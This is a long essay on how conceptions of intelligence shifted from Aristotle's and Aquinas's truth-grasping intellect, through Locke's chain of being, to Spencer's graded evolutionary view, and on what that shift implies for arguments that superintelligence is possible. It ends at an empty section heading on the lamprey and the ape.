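# From divine reason to evolved problem-solving: how definitions of intelligence changed, and what the change implies for superintelligence

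## What "intelligence" has meant, and why the meaning matters for superintelligence

Intelligence is a general name for the abilities that let a living thing, or perhaps a machine, understand its situation and act well in it. No definition is generally accepted. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle meant a power to grasp truths that hold everywhere and always, which they thought humans have and other animals lack. Many psychologists, biologists and computer scientists now mean a capacity to solve problems, which a creature can have to a greater or lesser degree. The difference matters for superintelligence, the idea of a mind far above the human one, because the question of whether intelligence could exceed the human level arises more naturally if intelligence comes in degrees than if a being either has it or lacks it.

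### The older words and the scientific term

The English word "intelligence" covers several older words that did not mean quite the same thing. Aristotle's term was *nous*, which Latin translators rendered as *intellectus*, according to the dictionary entry *Origin and history of intellect*. English acquired both "intellect" and "intelligence" in the late fourteenth century. The earliest sense of "intelligence" in that entry is the highest faculty of the mind, a capacity for comprehending general truths, which is close to Aristotle's meaning.

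Medieval writers made finer distinctions. According to Hyperlogos' entry *intelligence*, the twelfth-century monk Isaac of Stella held that reason (*ratio*) perceives the immaterial forms of material things, intellect (*intellectus*) perceives the forms of immaterial things, and intelligence (*intelligentia*) has God as its immediate object. A century later, Thomas Aquinas distinguished mainly between intellect, which grasps what a thing is apart from any particular instance, and discursive reason, which moves step by step from one truth to another. We use intellect to see at once that a whole is greater than its part, and discursive reason to work through a proof in Euclid.

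Hobbes, Locke and Hume rejected the scholastic theories associated with the term *intellectus* and wrote of "the understanding" instead. The philosopher Stephen Cave points out in *Intelligence* that English-language philosophers never took to the word "intelligence", preferring "reason", and that it overtook "reason" in public debate only after psychologists had adopted it. In ordinary speech, people praised one another's "genius", "wit" or "talent". The historian David Brydan says in *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan* that those words also covered character, temperament and spirituality, which "intelligence" later did not.

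Biologists used "intelligence" as a systematic scientific term before psychologists did. George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, published *Animal Intelligence* in 1882. As Zipory explains in *Intelligence*, "reasoning" stood for an absolute ability that a creature either has or lacks, and Romanes wanted a word for something that occurs at many levels. He looked for intelligence even in microscopic animals. *Consciousness reduced* (Jarrett, 2020) retells how he watched two of them wrestling in a dish of water and found it hard to believe that no intelligence moved them.

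Psychologists then applied the word to people, and attached numbers to it. Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that a single real thing, "general intelligence" or *g*, lies behind performance on different mental tests. A year later Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a test to pick out French schoolchildren who needed separate teaching, by comparing each child with the typical level for each age. William Stern proposed turning the comparison into a quotient, and Lewis Terman of Stanford built the idea into his 1916 revision of the test:

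IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ chronological age)

An eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. Brydan notes on the history-of-science site Sabers en acció that a test could, for the first time, express a person's intelligence as a single number. Nearly two million American servicemen took tests of this kind during the First World War, and by 1925 Terman's tests were selling a million and a half copies a year.

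In 1914 Stern defined intelligence as "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life" (quoted in Etymonline), a definition that no longer refers to universal truth. Psychologists began measuring intelligence before they had agreed on what it was. Goodey (2011) reports in *A History of Intelligence and "Intellectual Disability"* that Binet, Truman Kelley and Cyril Burt all said at some point that a scientific definition of intelligence was impossible, and that this did not matter because they could measure it anyway.

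### Two conceptions

On the truth-grasping conception, intelligence is the power to know general truths. Someone who understands why the angles of any flat triangle add up to two right angles knows something they could not learn by sight alone, since we only ever see particular triangles. Such knowledge may lead to practical success, but it would count as intelligence even if it didn't. People can use this power well or badly, and some are quicker than others, but having it at all sets a being apart. Zipory writes that until the nineteenth century, people took human intelligence as evidence of a fundamental difference between humans and animals, because they believed only humans were both spiritual and biological beings. Aristotle called the intellect something divine, and Aquinas thought angels had a higher form of it.

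On the problem-solving conception, intelligence is the capacity to reach goals, especially in unfamiliar conditions. A rat shows some intelligence when it finds a new route to food after an experimenter blocks the old one. Truth matters as a means to reaching goals, since a rat with a false picture of the maze may not find the food. This conception doesn't restrict intelligence to humans or even to living things. Something is more intelligent if it can solve harder problems, a wider range of problems, or the same problems with less help. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer a recent version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals and deny that it is one unified capacity.

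Darwin's century did not cleanly replace one conception with the other. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) describes a historic shift from a faculty that all humans possess equally and wholly to one that some possess more than others. But he also finds gradation in Aristotle, whose *Politics* ranks masters above slaves, men above women and humans above other animals by their share of reason. Goodey, working from conduct manuals, religious writings and medical treatises, puts the formative period between the Reformation and 1700, well before any IQ test. Zipory puts the turning point in the nineteenth century. The two dates can be reconciled because people ranked one another by their wits long before "intelligence" became a scientific term.

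Opinion about animal intelligence also went back and forth. Multiple Intelligences Oasis' *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024) traces it from Descartes, who thought animals were automata, through Locke, Hume and Rousseau, who allowed them something like human perception and understanding, to Darwin, who saw continuity between animal and human minds. In the early and middle twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner again rejected the idea of animal intelligence.

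Both conceptions have defenders in 2026. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six current definitions (IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction) and proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Any system that does both would qualify. Philosophers who follow Aquinas still hold that the power to grasp universals is different in kind from anything an animal or a machine has. Others draw a sharp boundary without relying on theology. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a view that ties intelligence to self-consciousness and so separates sentient beings from "merely algorithmic" systems that operate without experience. The newsletter writer luccogzest, in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, suspects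 that many people who seem to disagree about whether AI is intelligent are using different ideas of intelligence.

Chen starts from the claim that "intelligence" has denoted one specific concept for over 600 years, which is hard to reconcile with the history of the word. Later in the paper, Chen describes a more useful idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap noticed that scholars arguing over the definition of "probability" meant two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and he thought no broader concept could cover both. "Intelligence" may be a similar case. If so, pointing to a clever crow doesn't refute anyone in Aristotle's tradition, because they never disputed that crows are clever. There would still be a real disagreement over whether humans have some power beyond problem-solving. A machine might then far exceed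 humans in the problem-solving sense of intelligence while having no intelligence at all in the other sense.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of degree | Having more or less of the same capacity | A fast reader and a slow reader |
| Difference of kind | Having a capacity that the other lacks altogether | A slow reader and a cat looking at the page |
| Graded view | The view that intelligence is one sort of capacity, present in greater or lesser degree across living things and possibly machines | A bee, a crow and a child all have some of it |
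| Functional definition | A definition of intelligence by what a system achieves, whatever its material and whatever it experiences | Compare "clock": anything that keeps time is one, with springs or with quartz |
| Single scale | An ordering that places any mind above, below or level with any other | Compare height, which ranks any two people |
| Dominance | Being at least as good as another mind in every domain considered and better in at least one | A pupil who ties with a classmate in French and beats her in everything else |
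| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest | A system far better than the best people at physics, law, strategy and nearly everything else; a chess program falls short |

Even the basic premise of functional definitions is contested. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents one such dispute. One side argues that people would call an entity profoundly intelligent if it answered any question accurately, even if it had no way to move or act, and that demanding a body only of AI is a human-centred bias. Their critic finds the charge of bias unfair. Intuitions about such an entity show that intelligence does not obviously require a body, but they leave open whether correct answers are enough. The truth-grasping conception differs from functional definitions on this second question.

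Minds can be compared by dominance without putting them on a single scale, so nobody has to decide how much skill at navigation is worth a given skill at arithmetic. If a₁, …, aₙ are mind A's levels of performance in n domains and b₁, …, bₙ are mind B's, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i. But many pairs of minds can't be ranked this way, because each is ahead in some domain. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, it is not meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimp is the most intelligent, since each has the abilities its own way of life requires. Someone who compares minds by dominance can accept that and still say that some other mind might outperform all three in every domain.

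The definition of superintelligence in the table is Nick Bostrom's, from his 2014 book of that name. It is looser than dominance because "virtually all" allows for a few domains where humans stay ahead, but it is also stricter because a narrow lead would not count as "greatly" exceeding anyone. Yudkowsky sets a harder test in *Superintelligent*. In every cognitive domain, the system must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform optimally. The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where humans can play perfectly and no system can do better.

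Recent political usage has made the word "superintelligence" less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A spam filter meets that definition, whereas the debate about minds above the human level uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense.

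### Picturing a higher mind and having reason to think one possible

People often confuse the question of whether anyone can imagine a mind above the human one with the question of whether there is reason to think such a mind is possible. How easily we can imagine something is a poor guide to whether it is possible. Inventors drew perpetual-motion machines in convincing detail for centuries, although physics rules them all out, and mathematicians prove theorems about thousand-dimensional spaces that nobody can visualise.

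The graded view makes superintelligence easier to picture, as a mind as far above a person as a person is above a dog. But medieval Christians readily imagined minds above their own without this view, so it cannot be the only route to the idea. Cave suggests another reason why people so readily imagine superintelligence and fear it. For centuries, European thinkers used claims of superior intellect to justify the rule of masters over slaves, colonisers over the colonised and men over women. On Cave's account, people raised to believe that the cleverest should rule will expect cleverer machines to rule them. This is a plausible explanation of the fear, but Cave presents it as a hypothesis about cultural influence and does not test it. Even if it is correct, it is not evidence about whether a superintelligence could exist.

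### What the modern argument needs

The case for the possibility of superintelligence rests on four premises, which the following sections examine in turn.

1. Intelligence comes in degrees.
2. The degrees have an order, so that one mind can stand above another.
3. Humans are not at the top of what is possible.
4. Something could get higher.

Each premise can fail even if the ones before it hold. Athletic ability comes in degrees, but there may be no way to rank a weightlifter against a marathon runner. A ranking may also have a ceiling, as skill at noughts and crosses does, and humans might already be at or near the ceiling for intelligence. And a higher level of intelligence might be possible in principle even if no process, whether evolution, engineering or the improvement of human brains, ever reaches it. Someone who holds the truth-grasping conception is likely to object to the first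 premise, arguing that cleverness comes in degrees but intellect proper is something else. A biologist who accepts degrees may object to the second, because of the earlier point about dogs, crows and chimps. Even if all four premises are granted, they show only that a higher mind is possible, not when one might arrive or what it would want.

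## Reason as something divine, and the minds ranked above ours

Aristotle thought that other animals lack intellect, that humans have it only weakly and intermittently, and that God has it in full. Christian theologians later placed ranks of angels between humans and God. So thinkers who drew a sharp line between human and animal minds also believed in minds far above the human one.

### From feeding to thinking

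In *On the Soul* (often cited as *De Anima*), Aristotle uses "soul" to mean whatever makes a living thing alive, so plants have souls too. Souls differ in their powers. Plants have only the nutritive power, which covers feeding, growth and reproduction. Animals also perceive. Every animal has at least the sense of touch, so it feels pleasure and pain, and therefore has appetite, because it wants pleasure and avoids pain. Many animals can also move from place to place. Humans can do all of this and can also think. Aristotle adds that the power of thinking may also belong to another order of beings, like us or superior to us.

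These powers form a series in which each depends on the ones before it. Every mortal thing that perceives also feeds itself, but plants feed themselves without perceiving. Aristotle compares the series to geometrical figures. A square potentially contains a triangle, since a diagonal divides it into two triangles, but a square is not a higher degree of triangle. For the same reason, he thinks a single definition covering every kind of soul would tell us little about any of them. He therefore ranks living things by which powers they have, whereas the graded view ranks them by how much they have of one capacity.

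He credits many animals with imagination, by which he means the images that perception leaves behind, and these images guide what the animals do. A dog needs only such images to go back to the yard where someone once fed it. But he denies that animals have beliefs. He argues that to believe something is to be convinced of it, and that conviction takes reasoning.

### Taking in a form without its matter

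In Book III of *De Anima*, Aristotle models thinking on perception. When someone sees a stone, the soul receives the stone's form without the stone itself. A form is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is, or gives it a quality such as redness.

*Why the Intellect Cannot Have a Bodily Organ*, by the philosopher Caleb Cohoe, offers a reading of what Aristotle means by "taking on a form". When an apple ripens, it takes on the form of red and loses its green. When someone looks at the ripe apple, their power of sight also takes on the form of red, but it loses no earlier colour and does not itself turn red. It starts doing what it could already do. Cohoe calls this a "preservative change", and on his reading Aristotle thinks that any cognitive power that takes on a form in this way is thereby aware of something. An intellect that understands what a horse is has taken on the form of a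 horse without becoming one. All horses share that form, so understanding extends beyond the particular things we see.

### Why he thought intellect has no organ

Aristotle held that the intellect, unlike sight or hearing, has no bodily organ. He argued from the premise that we can think about anything. A power that receives forms must lack them beforehand, because any form already present would interfere, as tinted glasses keep the wearer from seeing white. Every part of the body has qualities of its own, such as warmth, so an intellect with an organ would be unable to think about some things. Since Aristotle believed the intellect has no such limit, he concluded that it has no organ. He compared the intellect before it thinks to a blank writing tablet.

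Aristotle also observes that we hear less well for a while after a very loud noise, and see less well after a bright light. But thinking about something highly intelligible leaves us better able to think about less intelligible things afterwards. He takes this as a sign that the senses depend on the body and intellect does not.

The observation carries little weight, since people do tire after hours of mathematics. Critics have faulted the main argument too. Cohoe quotes Charles Kahn, who found Aristotle's reasons surprisingly weak, and reports that others blame them on ignorance of the brain, since Aristotle thought the heart was the organ of perception and imagination. Cohoe replies that this mistake matters little, because Aristotle held that we never think without an image and that images do need an organ. He could therefore accept that a blow to the head disrupts thought and still deny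 that the brain does the understanding.

The premise that a receiver must lack what it receives looks more doubtful now than it did in ancient Athens. A memory chip has a fixed physical nature, yet it can store pictures in any colour and texts on any subject, because a stored pattern needn't share the qualities of what it represents. Cohoe's version of the argument relies less on that premise. He writes that a bodily organ exists at a particular place and time, so it could at best register the shapes of individual triangles, whereas understanding what a triangle is covers all of them. His argument leaves open whether a physical system could represent something general by the way it uses its patterns. People who believe in thinking machines say it could.

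### The active intellect

In the following half-page chapter, Aristotle distinguishes an intellect that "becomes" all things, by receiving their forms, from one that "makes" all things, much as light turns colours that could be seen into colours that are seen. He describes this active intellect as separate, unmixed with anything else, immortal and eternal, and he mentions it nowhere else in his surviving works.

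Readers have never agreed on whose intellect this is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Aristotle's Psychology*, Aquinas took it to be a power of the human soul, while the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias took it to be God. Christopher Shields argues in the encyclopedia's supplement *The Active Mind of De Anima iii 5* that the wording cannot settle the matter. The closing phrase alone can be translated from the Greek in at least four ways, and the philosopher Franz Brentano wrote some seventy pages of commentary on the chapter.

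Aquinas's reading implies that each person has a power that can outlast the body. Alexander's implies that humans understand things only because a mind above theirs makes it possible, so nobody would need to infer that mind's existence by extending a scale of minds upwards.

### Contemplation, and what God thinks about

Aristotle's ethics gives intellect an even higher place. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that the best human life is one of contemplation, which for him means dwelling on truths already known more than looking for new ones. He says we can contemplate for longer than we can do anything else, and that it requires little equipment and no company. People go to war for the sake of peace and into politics for power or reputation, but contemplation is done only for its own sake. Aristotle calls intellect divine, or at least the most divine thing in us, and says that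 it is what each person most truly is. He therefore rejects the advice that mortals should keep to mortal thoughts.

Aristotle thinks contemplation is the best thing a mind can do, partly because it leads to nothing else. If intelligence is defined as problem-solving, such an activity would hardly count as a display of it.

His God does only this. In Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that God always lives the kind of life we enjoy only briefly, at our best. He asks what such a being would think about. If it thought about nothing, it would be no more admirable than someone asleep. If something else determined its thinking, that other thing would be better than it. And if it turned from the best subject to any other, the change would be for the worse. Aristotle concludes that God always thinks about the best thing there is, which is God, and describes this activity as "a thinking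 on thinking".

No functional definition of intelligence could measure Aristotle's God, because it has no unmet goals and nothing left to learn, and so never solves a problem. Bostrom's superintelligence would be better than us at law and strategy, which this God does not practise.

Aristotle also believed in lesser unmoved beings below God. He thought every eternal motion in the heavens needed its own mover, so he used the astronomy of his day to count the movers. The astronomers' models needed 33 rotating spheres to carry the sun, moon and planets. Aristotle added 22 to stop the motion of one planet's spheres from disturbing the next, for a total of 55, or 47 without certain motions of the sun and moon. He ranked the movers in the same order as the motions they cause. Christian readers later identified such movers with angels.

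### Aquinas on reasoning as a weakness

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar who joined Aristotle's philosophy to Christian doctrine, argued that intellect and discursive reason are one power working in two ways, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect?* He compares reasoning to movement and understanding to rest, and notes that the same nature carries a stone to the ground and keeps it there. In his account, human reasoning starts from principles we grasp at once, proceeds from them in steps, and returns to them to check its conclusions.

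On this account a mind reasons only while it does not yet understand. In *Whether an angel's knowledge is discursive?*, Aquinas attributes human souls' need to reason to "the feebleness of their intellectual light", whereas people today tend to treat long and difficult reasoning as evidence of a powerful mind. A stronger mind would see at first glance everything that follows from a principle. It would find Pythagoras's theorem in Euclid's axioms as readily as we see that a whole is greater than its part.

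Patrick Quinn argues in *Aquinas's Model of Mind* (1996) that Aquinas took the angelic intellect as his standard for minds in general and judged the human intellect deficient by comparison. Quinn says that Aquinas is pointing to a defect when he calls us "rational". Quinn also asks what use it would be to know every implication of a proposition. It would clearly be useful in mathematics, at least, where anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, but a mathematician may spend a career finding only a handful.

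Aquinas thought that humans differ from animals in kind, but that the difference between humans and angels is much closer to one of degree. In the article on reason and intellect, he says that animals cannot reach truth at all, while humans reach, imperfectly, the same truth that angels know. Angels are a different species from humans, but their knowledge belongs to the same genus as human reason and differs from it as the perfect from the imperfect.

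The first premise of the modern argument is that intelligence comes in degrees. Aquinas would have rejected that premise as a claim about all living things, but he had no doubt that there are minds above ours. Someone can therefore deny that animals have any intellect without placing humans at the top.

### How angels know things

Aquinas ranks humans last among the intelligences. He explains why in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, abridged in English as *Of God and His Creatures*. The human intellect has to start from images the senses supply and extract something general from them, as a child who has seen several dogs comes to grasp what a dog is. Aquinas holds that a higher power must have a higher object, so a mind without a body knows directly the kind of thing we have to extract from images. It therefore needs no active intellect to do the extracting. Distance doesn't affect it, because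 distance affects only the senses, and its understanding is outside time.

According to Aquinas, angels do not infer either. They understand syllogisms, and they see effects in causes and causes in effects, but they never learn anything new by reasoning from one to the other. He compares them with someone who sees an object and its reflection in a mirror at the same moment.

Aquinas also ranks angels among themselves by how few ideas they need. In *Whether the higher angels understand by more universal species* ("species" here means something like "ideas"), he starts from God, who knows everything through the divine essence alone. Every created mind needs more than one idea, and the lower the mind, the more it needs. He sees something similar in people. Some cannot follow a point until a teacher has explained every detail, while others grasp many things from a few.

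Aquinas considers the objection that the highest angels should have the vaguest knowledge, because they know through the most general ideas and general ideas usually tell us less. Someone who knows only that Socrates is an animal knows him less well than someone who knows he is human. Aquinas replies that "knowing something universally" has two meanings. It can mean knowing only the general features of a thing, which is inferior, or knowing each thing in full through one general idea, which is better. The Thomist handbook chapter *Angelic Nature And Knowledge* gives the example of an angel's idea of a lion, which represents both the nature of lions and the individual lions that exist. A rough human parallel is Newton's law of gravitation. Someone who understands it can account for tides, falling apples and the orbit of the moon without a separate rule for each, though unlike an angel they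 have to do the calculations.

Aquinas thus ranks minds from slow human learners up through the angels. The ranking has a top, because no mind can know everything through fewer than one idea. It depends on how a mind knows, so two minds could answer every question identically and still hold different ranks.

Aquinas's reasons for believing in angels are less impressive than his description of them. In *Of God and His Creatures*, he argues that the highest member of a lower order always touches the lowest member of the next. Because the human soul is an intelligence joined to a body, he reasons, it must be the lowest intelligence, with bodiless ones above it. Another argument is that the imperfect presupposes the perfect. Human understanding is imperfect because it takes its material from the senses, so a more perfect understanding must exist before it. These arguments assume that neighbouring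 orders always meet and that every imperfect thing has a perfect counterpart.

In *On angels and human beings* (2010), Bernardo Carlos Bazán examines Aquinas's proofs that angels exist and accepts none of them. The proofs that meet Aquinas's own standard for a philosophical proof reason from the motions of the heavens, as Aristotle had, and they failed when the old astronomy was abandoned. The rest depend on theology. Bazán objects in particular to how Aquinas disputes Aristotle's count of heavenly movers. Aquinas says there may well be angels too exalted to move any sphere, which is logically possible, and then treats them as real. Bazán replies that something's being possible doesn't show that it exists.

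### Locke's argument from the fish and the birds

By Locke's time, educated Europeans had long pictured the universe as a chain of being, with every kind of thing in its place between God and nothingness. David Oderberg, who wants to revive a pared-down version of the idea, describes its history in *Restoring the hierarchy of being* (2021). He follows the historian Arthur Lovejoy, who found three principles in the idea. Plenitude means that every possible kind of thing actually exists. Continuity means that wherever a kind could exist between two others, it does. Gradation means that all things fall in an order from least to most perfect.

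John Locke turned this picture into an argument in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, published in 1689. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In the visible world, species descend from us by small steps, without gaps.
2. An infinitely powerful, wise and good God designed the universe, and it suits that design for species to ascend above us by equally gentle steps.
3. We are much further from God's infinite perfection than from the lowest state of being.
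4. So there are probably far more species of creatures above us than below us.

Locke supports the first premise with creatures that seem to fall between two kinds. He cites fish that fly, and water birds with cold blood that taste so much like fish that the Church lets scrupulous people eat them on fast days. He adds seals, which live on land and in the sea, and porpoises, which have the warm blood and entrails of a pig. He also mentions reports of mermaids, without vouching for them. He then says that some animals seem to have as much knowledge and reason as some people. Aquinas could not have accepted this, since he put a boundary between animals and humans. Locke needs the claim because a gap there would break the series at the step nearest to us.

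He calls this conclusion only probable, and he admits that we have no clear idea what any of these higher species are like.

Joseph Addison brought the argument to a much wider public in *No. 519* of *The Spectator*, dated 25 October 1712. He quotes Locke's passage in full and adds some natural history. Some shellfish grow on rocks and die as soon as they are pulled off, so they are barely above dead matter. Other creatures have only touch and taste, and others also have hearing, smell or sight. If the scale rises this regularly up to humans, Addison says, then "by a parity of Reason" we may suppose it keeps rising beyond them.

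He also argues that God would fill the scale out of generosity. Existence benefits only beings that can perceive, so God would make a kind of perceiving being for every degree of perception. If God had made only one species, all the others would have missed the happiness of existing.

### What is left without God's goodness

Locke's fish and birds illustrate an unbroken series of creatures below us, but without some further premise they are not evidence about what is above us. A person on the top rung of a ladder sees an unbroken series of rungs below, and so does a person halfway up.

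Probability makes the point more exact. Let E be the unbroken descent of species below us, and A the existence of species above us. E is evidence for A only if

P(E | A) > P(E | not A),

that is, only if we would expect the descent more strongly in a world with higher creatures than in a world without them. Locke's God provides the connection. A maker who filled every step below us has shown a liking for full ladders, and would presumably fill the steps above us too. If we take away this maker and put nothing in its place, the two probabilities are about equal, and the flying fish leave the odds of A where they were.

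Something other than God could supply the connection, such as a natural process that produces minds at many levels, with no reason to expect ours to be the highest. Modern arguments that extrapolate from animals through humans to something higher need such a substitute.

The third premise, about our distance from God, supports the argument less than it seems to. Addison concedes that however many creatures God makes, an infinite gap will remain between the highest of them and God. The gap would therefore be infinite wherever the scale ended, even just above humans. So the distance shows that there is room above us, but not how much of it is occupied.

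Aquinas had reached much the same conclusion four centuries earlier without Locke's observations about fish. He argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that angels vastly outnumber material things, because God chiefly intends the perfection of the universe and so creates more perfect things in greater abundance. Only the theological premise, then, can support the conclusion by itself. Without it, Locke is left with his opening claim that higher species are conceivable and not contrary to reason, which is much weaker than the claim that they probably exist.

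### Minds that nobody could make

Readers of Aquinas or Addison had no reason to think that anyone could produce a mind above the human one.

God created each angel at its rank. Angels have all their ideas from the moment they are created and do not acquire more by study, so a lower angel can't rise to a higher rank by learning. They do not breed, and on Aquinas's account each is the only member of its species, so there is no population for a breeder to improve. If understanding has no bodily organ, a craftsman couldn't build an angel either, because no arrangement of matter could understand anything.

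On this picture, humans also had to stay at their own rank. Oderberg quotes Lovejoy's remark that "man's duty was to keep his place", and eighteenth-century writers applied the same rule to servants and labourers. Oderberg thinks this social use was a mistake even on the theory's own terms, because a king and a serf have the same nature and differ only in their roles. Aquinas did allow humans one way to rise. Quinn explains that God can enlighten a human mind after death so that it knows without the senses, somewhat as angels do. This is a gift that human effort alone could not bring about.

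Aquinas, then, accepted the modern argument's premise that humans are not at the top of what is possible. He would have rejected its last premise, that something could get higher, if that means a mind could do so by growth or by someone's design.

That began to change in the eighteenth century. Oderberg reports Lovejoy's view that thinkers "temporalised" the chain by turning its fixed ranks into stages that nature passes through one after another. A rank above ours could now be one that did not exist yet. In Friedrich Schelling's philosophy, even God became part of this process.

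### Angels and computers

The Vatican draws on Aquinas's account of intellect in its present teaching about AI, and a few philosophers have also returned to his account of angels. Howard Kainz of Marquette University wrote his master's thesis on these angels in the 1960s, as he recalls in *Certain Angelic Characteristics of Computers*, and noticed some parallels when he later learned about computers. His article *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology* (2011) compares a processor, which works quickly and without moving parts, to an angel's knowledge of itself. It also compares a hard drive to an angel's memory, which stores ideas but no sensations, and the operating system that comes with a computer to the ideas an angel has from the start. Human beings, by contrast, must process information in sequence, according to the version published in Catholic Exchange.

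But computers, like humans, process information in sequence. A processor carries out one instruction after another, and even when thousands of processors work side by side, later results depend on earlier ones. Computers do this extremely fast, but Aquinas's angels are superior because they know without reasoning, not because they reason faster. By Aquinas's test, a computer that works things out step by step resembles us more than it resembles an angel. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, a reply to the comparison between computers and angels, argues that angels know things intuitively and non-discursively, so the analogy has a gap that nothing can bridge. It also recommends the gifts of the Holy Spirit, rather than computers, to anyone who wants to rise in the order of knowers.

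Mathematics gives this objection some support. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no step-by-step procedure can determine, for every statement of formal logic, whether it follows from given axioms. A mind that saw at once everything contained in the axioms would know this for every statement. So even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not do in general what Aquinas says angels do with the truths they know naturally, and as far as anyone knows, humans can't either.

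Chatbots have made the comparison with angels tempting again, because their answers seem to arrive whole. In *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan notes that Aquinas's angels only simulate the sounds of speech when they appear to people, and he finds the output of language models similar in that respect. But he denies that the models have what makes angels intelligent. He argues that, for Aquinas, a mind is free of material limits in that it can grasp the nature of anything and set its own purposes. In his view, a language model does neither. It recombines what people have written, and its sentences are not its own speech.

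Jagannathan also says that nothing a model does is truly discursive. This was easier to say in 2024, when most chatbots began answering immediately. Models now routinely write out long chains of intermediate steps and drop the ones that fail, and they do better on hard problems as a result. This looks very much like Aquinas's movement from one known thing to another. Jagannathan could answer that steps are not reasoning unless someone understands them, since for Aquinas reasoning begins and ends in understanding. That answer is consistent, but it means that nothing a model does could show that it reasons. The disagreement then depends on whether understanding is something beyond what a system can do, which is where the truth-grasping and functional conceptions differ.

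*From Angels to Artificial Agents?* (2024), an article in the theology and science journal *Zygon*, describes current AI systems as smart but without understanding or feeling. It proposes that people compare themselves with animals, angels and AI in an extended chain of being. AI is hard to place on this chain. Aristotle's series has no place for mortal beings that think without perceiving, so a system that feels nothing ranks below a dog, which feels pain and hunger. Yet the same system may prove theorems that the best mathematicians cannot. Angels did not pose this difficulty, because Aquinas thought they surpassed humans in every respect that counted towards their rank.

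## How evolution made intelligence a matter of degree

An intellect like the one Aristotle and Aquinas described could not have evolved by natural selection. Selection works on inherited traits that vary between individuals and affect how many offspring survive. Aristotle's intellect had no bodily organ for parents to pass on, and its best use, contemplation, served no purpose beyond itself. People had to think of reason as something a body does, more or less well, to stay alive before they could treat it as a biological trait.

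### Minds built from sensations

Much of this change came before Darwin. Rasmussen, in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin*, traces part of it through eighteenth-century arguments about insects. The French philosopher Étienne Condillac, who rejected Descartes's view of animals as automata, imagined a statue that receives the senses one at a time, beginning with smell. He thought smell alone would give the statue memories, which could grow into associations of ideas and even imagination. If so, thinking develops from sensing, which animals clearly do. Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather, went further in 1794, telling the "proud reasoner" to "call the worm thy sister". He saw evidence of design in the way a spider strengthens the weaker lines of its web, much as sailors support a mast with ropes.

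Natural theologians, who studied nature for evidence of God, distinguished instinct from reason. A bee can build hexagonal cells without being taught, so the entomologists William Kirby and William Spence credited the Creator with its skill. Charles Darwin argued instead that the instinct could have improved in small steps, each useful to the bees that had it. He had no fossil instincts to examine, as Rasmussen notes, so he pieced together a series from living species. Bumblebees make rough round cells, a Mexican stingless bee makes something in between, and honeybees make neat hexagons.

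### Spencer's definition

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), published four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Herbert Spencer defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations". He thought intelligence was the part of this adjustment that psychologists study, and that it consisted of correspondences between relations in the organism and relations in its environment.

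One of Spencer's examples is a worm that escapes from a mole. The ground shakes before the mole arrives, and when the worm feels the shaking, it climbs to the surface. The relation between the worm's sensation and its climb corresponds to the relation between the shaking and the mole's arrival, because it gets the worm out of the way in time. Spencer contrasts this with a storm-glass, an instrument in which crystals form when bad weather is coming. The weather alters the glass, but nothing further happens in the glass to prepare it for the storm.

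An organism can have more or fewer correspondences with its surroundings, and these can extend further in space and time or become more specific, more general or more complex. A plant adjusts to little besides the soil, air and light around it. A worm responds to what touches it but to almost no sights or sounds. A bird responds to distant sights and sounds, but it may starve in a winter that a person would have prepared for. A chemist who learns the proportions in which elements combine acquires a mental relation that matches one in the world.

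Spencer concluded that intelligence has no distinct grades. He thought the relations in the environment to which a mind adjusts grow in number and complexity by imperceptible steps, so there could be no point at which one kind of mind becomes inadequate and another has to take over. He regarded "instinct", "memory" and "reason" as convenient names for parts of a single process.

This conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. Whole numbers also increase in small, equal steps, but a child who has memorised them up to twenty has to stop there, while one who understands how to form the next number can go on indefinitely. The second child has an ability that the first lacks, even though the tasks form an even series.

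The ranking is also less definite than it looks, because Spencer saved his rule from a counterexample by letting it fit either order. He noticed that a tortoise far outlives a dog, although the dog responds to much more. He concluded that anyone who ranks long life highly should count the tortoise's long series of adjustments as a high degree of correspondence, and that anyone who ranks the dog higher should count its faster and more complex adjustments instead.

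Spencer's scale continues above human beings. He says that if an organism had a suitable response to every change that could affect it, and never failed to make that response, there would be "eternal existence and universal knowledge". People fall well short of this, since they die of diseases and accidents they did not foresee. Spencer had restored something like the top of the old hierarchy as the limit of a biological process, though he gave no reason to think any organism could reach it.

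### The lamprey, the ape and the human

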